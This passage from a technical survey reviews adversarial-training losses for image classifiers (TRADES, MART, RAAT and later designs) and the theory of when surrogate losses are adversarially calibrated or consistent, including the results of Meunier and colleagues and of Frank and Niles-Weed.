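Yin and Ruan (2024) add a term to an existing loss such as PGD training, TRADES or MART. They started from the Fisher-Rao norm, a measure of a network's complexity that depends on how its loss responds to its scores. For cross-entropy, they bounded this norm by the largest gap between the true class's score and any other class's score, averaged over examples. They then compared this gap on correctly classified and misclassified training images. In small networks, when the gap was larger on correctly classified images relative to misclassified ones, adversarial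 training raised the natural loss more after 10 epochs but less after 1,000.

The regulariser therefore changes sign during training. If V_C and V_M are its measures for correctly classified and misclassified images, the added term is

τ(V_C − V_M) in the first epoch and τ(V_M − V_C) in roughly the last ten to twenty-five.

A fuller version, LORE, also adds the term ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖² to the loss, for misclassified images early in training and for correctly classified images later. This term is like logit pairing, but it compares probabilities instead of logits.

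The link between V and the Fisher-Rao norm is loose. V measures only how unevenly the network spreads probability among the wrong classes. Yin and Ruan derived it as an approximate lower bound on the original gap, so reducing V need not reduce the gap.

They tested two versions of the regulariser on three losses and two networks, again with a million generated images. Natural accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. AutoAttack accuracy rose in six, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and fell in the other six, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. With standard TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy always fell. On the WRN-28-10, LORE raised natural accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 59.4% to 58.7%. Lowering β in TRADES has similar effects, so the proper control would be TRADES with a smaller β, but they kept β fixed.

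### Designs from 2025 and 2026

RAAT, the method that Wang, Ye and colleagues proposed, combines a smaller radius for boundary images with a new consistency term. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, x₁ and x₂, attacks both, and minimises

ℓ(x̂, y) + β·JS( p(t·x₁′ + (1 − t)·x₂′), t·p(x₁) + (1 − t)·p(x₂) ).

Here x̂ is the attacked image, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The attack uses a tenth of the usual radius if the image is near the boundary. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. RAAT++ is a version of RAAT that uses MART's boosted cross-entropy and adds MART's weighted KL term. RAAT builds on Cons-AT, which requires the predictions at x₁′ and x₂′ to agree.

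The stated aim is to let the network's internal representation change steadily with the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. But the new term still pulls predictions on attacked images towards predictions on clean ones, as TRADES does. The supporting theorem presents the term as a penalty on higher derivatives in the limit as the perturbation radius goes to zero, where the attacked and clean images coincide.

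*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) proposed RPAT, which similarly encourages the network's outputs to change smoothly. With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RPAT reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.72% for the earlier method ReBAT and 51.65% for a version of RAAT built on ReBAT's code.

AI systems now design such losses too. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' ability to improve machine learning methods, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote

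ℓ(x, y) + w·ℓ(x′, y) + 6w·KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ), with w = 1 − p_y(x′).

Its attack maximises a KL divergence, as in TRADES. The weight is the same as MART's, but it is calculated on the attacked image, so training concentrates on images that are still vulnerable. For the example image, w is 0.5 and the loss is 1.25.

### Which gains exceed the spread between runs

The runs by Wang, Ye and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because every method used the same code and training schedule. TRADES and MART used β = 6, the value recommended in their papers, and the consistency methods used β = 1. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

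| Training | Term changed from PGD training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 46.74 ± 0.37 | 50.96 ± 0.26 | 27.27 ± 0.20 | 20.00 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES | Attack; clean loss plus KL | 47.62 ± 0.17 | 51.88 ± 0.18 | 27.71 ± 0.42 | 20.02 ± 0.38 |
| MART | Boosted loss; weighted KL | 46.70 ± 0.33 | 50.89 ± 0.29 | 27.97 ± 0.26 | 21.07 ± 0.12 |
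| Cons-AT | Consistency between two copies | 47.72 ± 0.22 | 50.83 ± 0.37 | 27.74 ± 0.31 | 20.64 ± 0.22 |
| RAAT | Smaller radius near boundary; mixed copies | 47.94 ± 0.25 | 51.76 ± 0.24 | 27.81 ± 0.15 | 21.30 ± 0.14 |
| RAAT++ | RAAT plus MART's terms | 47.50 ± 0.18 | 52.10 ± 0.31 | 28.52 ± 0.11 | 22.12 ± 0.08 |

A rough test of a difference between two averages is whether it exceeds the sum of their standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, no later loss passes this test against TRADES, on either network. On CIFAR-100, only RAAT++ passes, with a gain of 0.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, all four pass, although Cons-AT barely does, and RAAT++ gains 2.1 points. RAAT and RAAT++ also beat PGD training in every column. However, they attack more copies of each image, and PGD training did not get the same extra computation.

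RAAT's clearest advantage on CIFAR-10 is its natural accuracy of 83.7% on ResNet-18, four points above TRADES at about the same robustness. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), smooth losses derived from consistency theory also beat TRADES on CIFAR-10, by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack over three runs.

The other gains are harder to judge because the published results don't include the spread between runs. If it is similar to the spread in the table, RPAT's 0.03-point lead over ReBAT and most of the AutoAttack gains from the Fisher-Rao regulariser are too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.9-point gain from adding RAAT to ReBAT is probably real. The older losses are still common starting points. For example, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which studied architectures, pre-training and optimisation, used only classic adversarial training and TRADES.

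## Calibration: comparing losses one input at a time

A surrogate loss is consistent if a learner with unlimited data who minimised it exactly would also minimise the robust error. Experiments can't show whether this holds, because they compare losses on a few datasets with imperfect training and attacks. Consistency concerns whole functions and data distributions, so researchers usually start with calibration, which concerns a single input.

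### One input, no attacker

The analysis of TRADES used the conditional risk C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) of a score α at an input whose label is positive with probability η. Its lowest value over all scores is C*_φ(η). Replacing φ with the 0-1 loss gives the conditional error, which is 1 − η for a positive score and η for a negative one. A surrogate is calibrated if a near-minimal conditional risk implies a near-minimal conditional error. More exactly, for every η and every tolerance ξ > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that any score with a conditional risk within δ of C*_φ(η) has a conditional error within ξ of min(η, 1 − η). At η = 1/2 both predictions are equally good, so every score meets the condition.

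The classical result comes from Tong Zhang (2004), Bartlett and colleagues, and Steinwart (2007). If the learner may choose any measurable function, a continuous margin loss is consistent exactly when it is calibrated. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative.

The slope matters because the derivative of the conditional risk at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, the risk is falling at zero, so a small positive score is better than zero. By convexity, every negative score is worse than zero. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all satisfy this condition. The loss max(−α, 0) does not, because it is not differentiable at zero. At η = 0.9, where the label is positive nine times out of ten, a score of α > 0 has a conditional risk of 0.1α and a score of −α has 0.9α, so the best score is zero.

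### Where the reduction to single inputs fails

Without an attacker, the surrogate risk is an average of conditional risks,

R_φ(f) = E[ C_φ(η(X), f(X)) ],

and a measurable function can take any value at one input regardless of its values elsewhere. The lowest possible risk is therefore the average of the lowest conditional risks. A function close to that minimum must be close to optimal at nearly every input, and calibration then gives it nearly the lowest possible error.

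With an attacker, the value of f at a point x′ affects the loss of every example within ε of x′. Take two equally common inputs on a line, 0 with a positive label and 1 with a negative label, and let ε = 0.6. Either example alone can have a robust error of zero, since f only needs the right sign throughout the ball of radius ε around it. But the point 0.5 lies in both balls, so whichever sign f has there, one of the two examples counts as an error. The lowest robust error is therefore 1/2, although the average of the separate minima is zero.

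The surrogate risk in this example is at least ½φ(c) + ½φ(−c), where c is the score at 0.5. This lower bound is the conditional risk of an input whose label is positive half the time. The attacker can create this tie between the labels by moving both examples to the same point, even though neither label is noisy.

### Calibration with an attacker

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, define the adversarial version of the conditional risk as

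η · sup φ(f(x′)) + (1 − η) · sup φ(−f(x′)),

with both suprema over the ball around x. It depends on f throughout the ball, but its lowest value is still C*_φ(η), because moving the input gains the attacker nothing when f is constant.

The conditional robust error is 1 − η if f is positive throughout the ball, η if f is negative throughout, and 1 if f changes sign. A loss is adversarially calibrated if a near-minimal conditional risk implies a near-minimal conditional robust error. Consistency requires calibration, since a distribution may put all its data on one input.

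The important case is now η = 1/2, where either prediction is optimal if there is no attacker. Under attack, a function that changes sign inside the ball has an error of 1, while one that keeps the same sign throughout the ball has an error of 1/2.

### Why no convex loss is calibrated

Meunier and colleagues prove that every convex margin loss fails at η = 1/2:

1. Convexity gives ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0) for every α, so a score of zero has the lowest conditional risk.
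2. For each n, let f_n be −1/n at x and 1/n everywhere else.
3. If the label is positive, the attacker leaves the input at x. If it is negative, the attacker moves it anywhere else in the ball. The loss is φ(−1/n) either way, and it approaches the minimum φ(0) as n grows.
4. Every f_n changes sign inside the ball, so its conditional robust error is always 1, twice the lowest possible value.

With the logistic loss and n = 100, the conditional risk is 1.007 and the minimum is 1. Any bounded function that changes sign in the ball also works if multiplied by a small enough constant, so the jump at a single point isn't essential.

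Meunier and colleagues also show that this is the only new obstacle for a continuous loss φ that never increases and is strictly decreasing near zero. Such a loss is adversarially calibrated exactly when it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and a score of α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

When η differs from 1/2, ordinary calibration forces the right sign at every point of the ball. At η = 1/2, the extra condition keeps all near-optimal scores away from zero. If f still took both a negative score a and a positive score b in the ball, the attacker would use a when the label is positive and b when it is negative. The conditional risk would then exceed that of a constant score b by at least ½(φ(a) − φ(b)). This gap can't shrink to zero, so f would not be near-optimal.

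### The sigmoid loss and its repair

Dropping convexity is not enough. The sigmoid loss, here in the form 1/(1 + e^α), satisfies φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α. At η = 1/2 all scores are therefore equally good, including zero, and the functions f_n defeat this loss too. Meunier and colleagues repair it by moving the curve to the right by some τ > 0:

φ_τ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)).

The table gives ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), the conditional risk at η = 1/2. Negative scores have the same values as positive ones.

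| Loss | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | As α grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | No limit |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.63 | 2.91 | No limit |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With the shift, zero is the worst score instead of one of the best. The risk of f_n approaches 0.73, while the risk of a large constant score of either sign is close to 0.50.

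The same repair works for all shifted odd losses, which are adversarially calibrated for every radius ε. These losses have the form φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ) with τ > 0, where ψ is a continuous, decreasing odd function that is bounded below and strictly decreasing near zero, and the constant λ keeps the loss non-negative.

The theorem holds for any positive τ, but in practice a small τ barely penalizes a function that outputs zero. For the sigmoid, the risk at zero exceeds the minimum by only about τ/4, which is 0.0025 at τ = 0.01. Shifted odd losses also level off at large negative margins, so badly misclassified inputs give gradient descent only small gradients.

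### Linear models and one-layer networks

Two earlier papers had encountered the same obstacle with restricted classes of functions. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear scores f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and ℓ2 attacks of size at most ε. The worst margin is y f(x) − ε, so an example counts as an error exactly when y f(x) ≤ ε. This condition depends only on the score at x, so the surrogate can be an ordinary margin loss with no supremum.

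A calibrated loss must make every score between −ε and ε worse than the best score outside that band. For a convex loss, φ(α) + φ(−α) is lowest at α = 0, in the middle of the band, so no convex loss qualifies. For bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that meet a condition on their shape, Bao and colleagues give an exact test:

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for all α between ε and 1.

The sigmoid passes for every positive shift. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1, passes if the shift is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In an illustration with ε = 0.1, training with a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of inputs within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss.

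In a later corrigendum, Bao and colleagues added that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if η always stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. This condition rules out ties caused by noisy labels, but over all measurable functions the attacker can still create ties. In the two-input example, η is always 0 or 1, so the condition holds. But take a function equal to 1/n at 0.5 and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, its risk under every convex surrogate approaches the minimum, while its robust error stays at 1 instead of 1/2.

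In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues moved on to generalised linear models and one-layer ReLU networks, and to the supremum-based losses that adversarial training uses. They proved that no convex, non-increasing loss gives a calibrated supremum-based surrogate for these networks. They also showed that the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), does give one, provided the output weights can be arbitrarily large. At η = 1/2, the conditional risk of this loss is 1 at a score of zero and 1/2 at any score of ρ or more.

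They suggest that uncalibrated losses may help explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than natural accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues point to a different cause, because their wide network came close to minimising the surrogate loss on its training images but was far less robust on new ones.

### Does a score of zero count as an error?

Bao et al. and Awasthi et al. use the definition of robust error given earlier, under which a score of exactly zero is wrong for both labels. Meunier et al. object that a classifier has to predict one of the labels, so the definition should fix a convention such as sign(0) = +1.

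Their counterexample has no attacker and a single input, whose label is positive half the time. A score of zero minimises every convex surrogate. If a score of zero counts as wrong for both labels, its error is 1, while any other score has an error of 1/2. No convex loss would then be consistent even in ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical theorem. With sign(0) = +1, a score of zero also has an error of 1/2, so the contradiction disappears.

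Bartlett and colleagues set sign(0) = −1 and remarked that the particular value is unimportant, although Meunier and colleagues write that the choice was not made explicit. However, the introduction by Bartlett and colleagues equates the probability of a wrong sign with the average of a loss that is 1 whenever y f(x) ≤ 0, and these differ when the score is zero and the label is negative.

The choice affects the three papers differently:

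- The proof by Meunier and colleagues uses scores of 1/n and −1/n, never zero, so it holds under either convention.
- The result of Bao and colleagues for linear models also holds under both. The weights have length 1, so a ball around an input with a score of zero contains points with strictly positive scores and points with strictly negative ones.
- The proof by Awasthi and colleagues for supremum-based convex losses depends on the convention, because it uses the function that is zero everywhere. With sign(0) = +1 this function predicts the same label throughout the ball, which is optimal at η = 1/2.

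The conclusion of Awasthi and colleagues still holds for one-layer networks if the input has at least two dimensions. Some network then changes sign inside the ball, and multiplying its output weights by 1/n gives a sequence that behaves like f_n. Meunier and colleagues state a general condition of this kind for restricted classes.

Fixing the sign also means that the failure appears only in sequences of functions that approach the zero function. The zero function itself now minimises both the convex surrogate and the robust error at η = 1/2, but sequences approaching it can minimise the surrogate in the limit without minimising the robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore stress that comparing exact minimisers, which is enough in ordinary classification, is not enough with an attacker.

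### Calibrated but not consistent

The original 2020 version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues showed that this is false for linear models, and the corrigendum withdrew the claim.

Their example spreads inputs evenly around the unit circle, with ε = √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Labels are positive on the right half, negative in the lower left quarter, and negative with probability 3/4 in the upper left quarter. A linear classifier through the origin is described by one number, the angle of its weight vector.

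| Choice of angle | Angle (radians) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest robust error | 0.79 | 50.0% |
| Shifted ramp loss | 0.13 | 52.6% |
| Shifted hinge loss | 0.14 | 52.6% |
| Shifted logistic loss | 0.14 | 52.6% |

The shifted sigmoid also leads to an angle of 0.13, and the calibrated losses do no better than the convex ones. At the best angle, the classifier is robustly correct on the upper right and lower left quarters, where the labels have no noise. At 0.13, part of the region where it robustly predicts a negative label falls in the noisy quarter, where 25% of the labels are positive.

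These experiments used a shift of 0.2. Under Bao and colleagues' corrected condition, this is too small for the ramp loss to be calibrated at every input in the unit ball. But it is large enough for inputs on the circle, and the sigmoid loss is calibrated at any positive shift, so the example is still valid.

A second example shows that the problem can remain even when a linear classifier with zero robust error exists. Positive inputs lie on a vertical line segment 0.109 to the right of the vertical axis and negative inputs on one 0.109 to the left, with ε = 0.1. A vertical boundary separates them robustly. But the positive segment extends upwards and the negative one downwards, so tilting the boundary increases most of the margins. The shifted sigmoid loss therefore produces a tilted boundary, with a robust error of 7.8%. A ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 does not decrease further for margins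 beyond 0.109, and it produces the vertical boundary.

Calibration treats the score at each input as a free choice, but in a linear model one weight vector sets all the scores. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous margin loss is consistent for such models on every distribution, whether or not one takes the loss's supremum over the perturbation ball. Restricting the classifier to linear models can make a surrogate loss fail even without an attacker. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that the linear classifier with the lowest convex surrogate risk can have an error close to 1 when another linear classifier has an error close to 0.

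These examples therefore don't show what happens when the learner may choose any measurable function. Meunier and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that shifted odd losses are consistent in that setting. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved it.

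## Consistency: which surrogate losses work for every data distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, with two classes and a learner that may choose any measurable function, a surrogate loss is consistent for every data distribution exactly when it satisfies one simple inequality.

A sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … minimises a risk if its values approach the lowest possible value. Write

R̃_φ(f) = E[ sup over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ(y f(x′)) ]

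for the supremum-based surrogate risk. The loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence that minimises R̃_φ also minimises the robust error. For a single distribution, this means that for every tolerance ξ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any function whose surrogate risk is within δ of the minimum has a robust error within ξ of its own minimum. The value of δ may depend on the distribution, so consistency alone doesn't tell us how fast the robust error falls.

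The definition uses sequences because a minimum may not exist. If the label is always positive, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score grows, so no finite score attains the lowest value.

### Two identical classes

In the simplest example of failure, two equally common classes are both distributed uniformly over the same ball of radius R around the origin, so the input carries no information about the label. Setting ε = 2R lets the attacker move any input to any other point in the ball.

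Every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 here, even without an attacker. A function that is negative everywhere has a robust error of exactly 1/2, so 1/2 is the lowest possible robust error. For a convex loss, the lowest surrogate risk is φ(0), which the zero function attains.

Now let f_n be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. As in the calibration proof, the attacker can always reach a margin of −1/n, here by moving negative examples to the centre and positive ones away from it. The attack succeeds on every example, whatever n is. The surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches its minimum as n grows. For the base-2 logistic loss, the values are:

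| Function | Surrogate risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| f_n with n = 10 | 1.074 | 1 |
| f_n with n = 100 | 1.007 | 1 |
| f_n with n = 1,000 | 1.0007 | 1 |
| Lowest possible value | 1 | 1/2 |

Frank and Niles-Weed adapted this example from the one that Meunier and colleagues used for calibration. It also works for a smaller ε if one replaces the centre with a grid of points so fine that every ball contains one of them.

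The threshold causes the failure in this example. If the classifier predicts the positive class only when f₁₀₀ exceeds 0.02, it always predicts negative, and its robust error is 1/2. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved more generally that a function with a nearly optimal adversarial convex loss also has a nearly optimal robust error, given a well-chosen threshold. The usual definition of robust error, however, fixes the threshold at zero.

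Frank calls the distribution in the counterexample "fairly atypical". Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that convex losses are consistent for many other distributions, depending on whether the most robust classifier is unique in a certain sense.

### The condition on the loss

The theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed concerns losses that are continuous and non-negative, never increase, and tend to zero as the margin grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

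C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). The inequality therefore holds when there is some α for which

φ(0) − φ(α) > φ(−α) − φ(0).

This condition means that the loss falls more when the margin moves from 0 to α than it rises when the margin moves from 0 to −α. If an input's two labels are equally likely, a score of α or −α then has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't meet the condition, by the same argument as in the calibration proof. The condition doesn't depend on the radius, the norm or the number of input dimensions.

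| Loss | φ(0) | C*_φ(1/2) | Scores that attain it | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (base 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | All | No |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | ρ or more, −ρ or less | Yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Only in the limit, as the score goes to ±∞ | Yes |

In the example with identical classes, the shifted sigmoid risk of f_n stays above 0.73, while the minimum is 0.5, so f_n doesn't minimise this surrogate and is no longer a counterexample.

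With ρ = 1, the ρ-margin loss is the hinge loss capped at 1. Any other cap below 2 would also make the hinge loss consistent. At a cap of exactly 2, ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) equals 1 for every α, so the condition fails. More generally, a loss with an upper bound below 2φ(0) is consistent, because when both labels are equally likely, the average loss at a very large score for either label is below φ(0).

A consistent loss need not be bounded, though. For example, a loss can equal the hinge loss for positive margins, 1 for margins between −1 and 0, and −α for margins α below −1. This loss grows without limit as the margin falls, but it meets the condition because the average at α = 1 is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Badly misclassified inputs still produce a gradient, unlike under the ρ-margin loss, but inputs with margins between −1 and 0 produce none.

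The condition also implies consistency without an attacker. Frank later showed that a loss is consistent in ordinary classification exactly when C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. Since C*_φ is highest at η = 1/2, the inequality holds for every η if it holds at 1/2.

Meunier and colleagues required the same inequality, in addition to ordinary calibration, in their result for single inputs. So for these losses calibration and consistency are equivalent, as they are without an attacker, provided the learner may choose any measurable function. The theorem also covers the ρ-margin loss, which Meunier and colleagues' sufficient condition does not cover because it requires the loss to be strictly decreasing on both sides of zero.

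Their conjecture about shifted odd losses also follows. For φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), the average ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) tends to λ as α grows, because the limits of the odd function ψ at +∞ and −∞ cancel. The loss at zero is λ − ψ(τ), which is greater than λ because ψ(τ) is negative.

### The attack as a movement of probability mass

The proof is difficult because overlapping balls prevent the learner from minimising the risk one input at a time. To get around this, Frank and Niles-Weed treat each class as a distribution of probability mass over the input space. An attack moves each bit of mass by at most ε, which produces a new distribution.

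The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r such that one can be turned into the other without moving any probability mass farther than r. An attacker who can move each input by at most ε can therefore reach exactly the distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. Other Wasserstein distances average the movement over all the mass, so a limit on one of them would let the attacker move a few inputs a long way.

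*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that R̃_φ(f), the average of the worst-case losses, equals the highest ordinary surrogate risk f can have on any data distribution the attacker can reach. Training thus becomes a game in which the learner chooses f and the attacker chooses where to move the probability mass.

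If the learner chooses first, the attacker responds to f, and the learner's lowest possible risk is the minimum of R̃_φ. If the attacker chooses first, the learner sees the moved data and faces an ordinary classification problem. Let η′ be the share of positive labels among the data now at a given point. The learner can treat each point separately, so its lowest possible risk is the average of C*_φ(η′) over the moved data.

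Choosing second can't be a disadvantage, so the attacker-first value is never above the learner-first value. The minimax theorem states that the two are equal:

min over f of R̃_φ(f) = max over attacks of E′[ C*_φ(η′) ],

where E′ is the average over the moved data and "min" means the lowest value that functions can approach. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved a minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss, along with the existence of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Frank and Niles-Weed extended the equality to surrogate losses and to distributions without a density.

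In the earlier example with opposite labels at 0 and 1, an attacker who chooses first can move both inputs to 0.5, where η′ is 1/2 and any classifier has an error of 1/2. The lowest robust error is also 1/2 when the learner chooses first. For the base-2 logistic loss, the lowest loss is 1 whichever side chooses first, and the learner attains it with a score of zero everywhere.

The proof uses the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, a standard result that equates the minimum of one convex problem with the maximum of another. For a non-convex loss, R̃_φ is not convex in f. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replaced φ(f) and φ(−f) by two separate functions h₁ and h₀, which only have to satisfy

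ηh₁ + (1 − η)h₀ ≥ C*_φ(η)

at every point and for every η between 0 and 1. They proved the equality for this larger convex problem, then showed that the additional freedom doesn't lower the minimum.

They also showed that there is a single attack that is optimal for every surrogate loss, and that an optimal attack is the strongest one against every function that minimises the surrogate risk. They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which a perturbation computed on one network also fools another. The evidence for adversarially trained networks is mixed. Perturbations from other networks did much less damage to Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network than direct attacks did. The theorem concerns exact minimisers and optimal attacks, though, and Frank and Niles-Weed left open how to compute such an attack.

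### From the surrogate risk to the robust error

Fix an optimal attack for the surrogate, and let f_n now be any sequence that minimises R̃_φ. For every n,

min R̃_φ ≤ ordinary surrogate risk of f_n on the attacked data ≤ R̃_φ(f_n).

The inequality on the left comes from the minimax theorem. The one on the right holds because the fixed attack is only one of those available against f_n. As n grows, R̃_φ(f_n) approaches the minimum, so both gaps close. This gives two conditions, known together as approximate complementary slackness:

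- Learner's condition: f_n comes close to minimising the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data.
- Attacker's condition: the fixed attack comes close to being the worst attack on f_n, as measured by φ.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that if both conditions also hold with the 0-1 loss in place of φ, then f_n minimises the robust error. The rest of the proof shows that each condition holds for the 0-1 loss if it holds for φ.

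The learner's condition carries over whenever φ is consistent without an attacker, so a minimising sequence attains the lowest possible error on optimally attacked data. Meunier and colleagues had already proved this for losses like the sigmoid, with or without a shift. It isn't enough for consistency, because when the two classes have the same distribution, leaving the data in place is an optimal attack, and every classifier then has an error of 1/2, including the bad functions from the counterexample.

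Only the attacker's condition can fail to carry over. In the same example, with n = 100 and the logistic loss, a negative input away from the centre has a score of −0.01 and is classified correctly. Moving it to the centre causes an error but raises its loss by only 0.014. Leaving the input in place is therefore almost the strongest attack as measured by the logistic loss, even though it causes no error.

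The condition C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) prevents this by keeping scores away from zero. Under this condition, there are positive numbers c and δ such that any score between −c and c has a conditional risk at least δ above the minimum, whatever the value of η. The sigmoid shifted by 1 works with c = 1 and δ = 0.19. By the learner's condition, the average excess risk on the attacked data goes to zero, so the share of attacked data with scores between −c and c does too. With δ = 0.19, an average excess of 0.019 allows at most 10% of the attacked data to have such scores.

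Suppose the fixed attack moves a positive example x to x′, and f_n(x′) is above c, but f_n misclassifies some other point in the ball around x. The loss is at least φ(0) at the misclassified point and at most φ(c) at x′. So the fixed attack's loss is below the worst attack's loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c), which is 0.23 for the shifted sigmoid. Under the attacker's condition, the average of this gap over all examples goes to zero, so the probability of such examples does too. The same argument works for negative examples.

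So in the limit, nearly every example with a misclassified point in its ball is also misclassified at x′. The robust error of f_n approaches its ordinary error on the attacked data, which approaches the lowest possible value on those data. By the minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss, this value can't exceed the lowest robust error, so f_n minimises the robust error in the limit. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, the proof also works for other perturbation sets that have similar minimax and existence theorems.

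### A direct bound for the ρ-margin loss

For the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), Frank and Niles-Weed proved a stronger result. For every function f, every distribution and every ρ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ R̃_ρ(f) − R̃*_ρ,

where R̃_ρ is the supremum-based risk for this loss and the stars mark the lowest possible values. If training brings the surrogate risk within 0.02 of its minimum, the robust error is within two percentage points of its own minimum. The proof takes three steps:

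1. The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so R_rob(f) ≤ R̃_ρ(f).
2. The lowest values are equal. Take any classifier and give it a score of ρ where it predicts the positive class and −ρ where it predicts the negative class. The worst-case loss of each example is then 1 if the ball contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the surrogate risk equals the robust error.
3. Subtracting the shared lowest value from both sides of the first inequality gives the bound.

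Frank and Niles-Weed derived the equality in the second step from the minimax theorem and the fact that C*_φ(η) is min(η, 1 − η) for both losses. The construction with scores of ρ and −ρ gives the equality directly. Frank later proved linear bounds, with larger constants, for all adversarially consistent losses.

The bound does not show how easy it is to reach a low surrogate risk. The ρ-margin loss is constant for negative margins, so an example contributes no gradient if the attack makes its margin negative. A smaller ρ brings the loss closer to the 0-1 loss but leaves fewer examples with a useful gradient. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing ρ, so only the size of ρ relative to the scores matters.

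### TRADES, several classes and actual training

The theorem covers losses that take the supremum of φ(y f(x′)), as PGD training does for two classes. It doesn't cover TRADES, which adds a robustness term to the loss on the clean input. But the counterexample also works against the version of TRADES that people use, where the robustness term is a KL divergence. The function f₁₀₀ gives the positive class a probability of 0.4975 almost everywhere and 0.5025 at the centre, so the accuracy term is almost at its minimum and the divergence is almost zero. At β = 6 the total is less than 0.001 above the lowest possible value, while the robust error is 1.

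In this example, f_n no longer approaches the minimum under the original two-class TRADES loss, because its robustness term, φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ), favours scores far from zero. With the base-2 logistic loss and λ = 1, f₁₀₀ has a total loss of 2.00, while a constant score of 1 has a total loss of 1.63. The original TRADES loss might still fail on other distributions.

With more than two classes, the negative half of the theorem also holds for cross-entropy. One can put all the data in two of the classes, give every other class a very low score, and use f_n as the difference between the remaining two scores. The positive half is harder to extend because a multi-class loss can depend on more than one margin. Frank and Niles-Weed cite work by Trillos and colleagues that extends some of the existence and minimax results to several classes, but their own theorem covers only two. *Fundamental Novel Consistency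 Theory* uses H-consistency bounds to treat several classes and restricted models.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any measurable function. In practice, the learner has only a finite training set. If the balls around training points with different labels don't overlap, a function can have almost zero surrogate loss on the training set and be wrong nearly everywhere else. A consistent loss would not by itself close the gap between training and test robustness that Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

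Finally, consistency assumes a minimising sequence, and gradient descent on a non-convex loss is not guaranteed to produce one. Li and Telgarsky proved that adversarial training of shallow ReLU networks can come arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error over all measurable functions. They allow general data distributions and perturbations of constant size, and they use convex losses and choose the decision threshold after training.

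## When convex losses are consistent, and how fast the error falls

No convex loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution. Most people still train networks with cross-entropy, which is convex in the scores, but they only need it to work on the distribution they have.

### Classes more than 2ε apart

The easiest case is data in which every positive example is more than 2ε from every negative one, so that no point lies in the balls of both classes. A classifier with zero robust error then exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct one for classes at least 2r apart:

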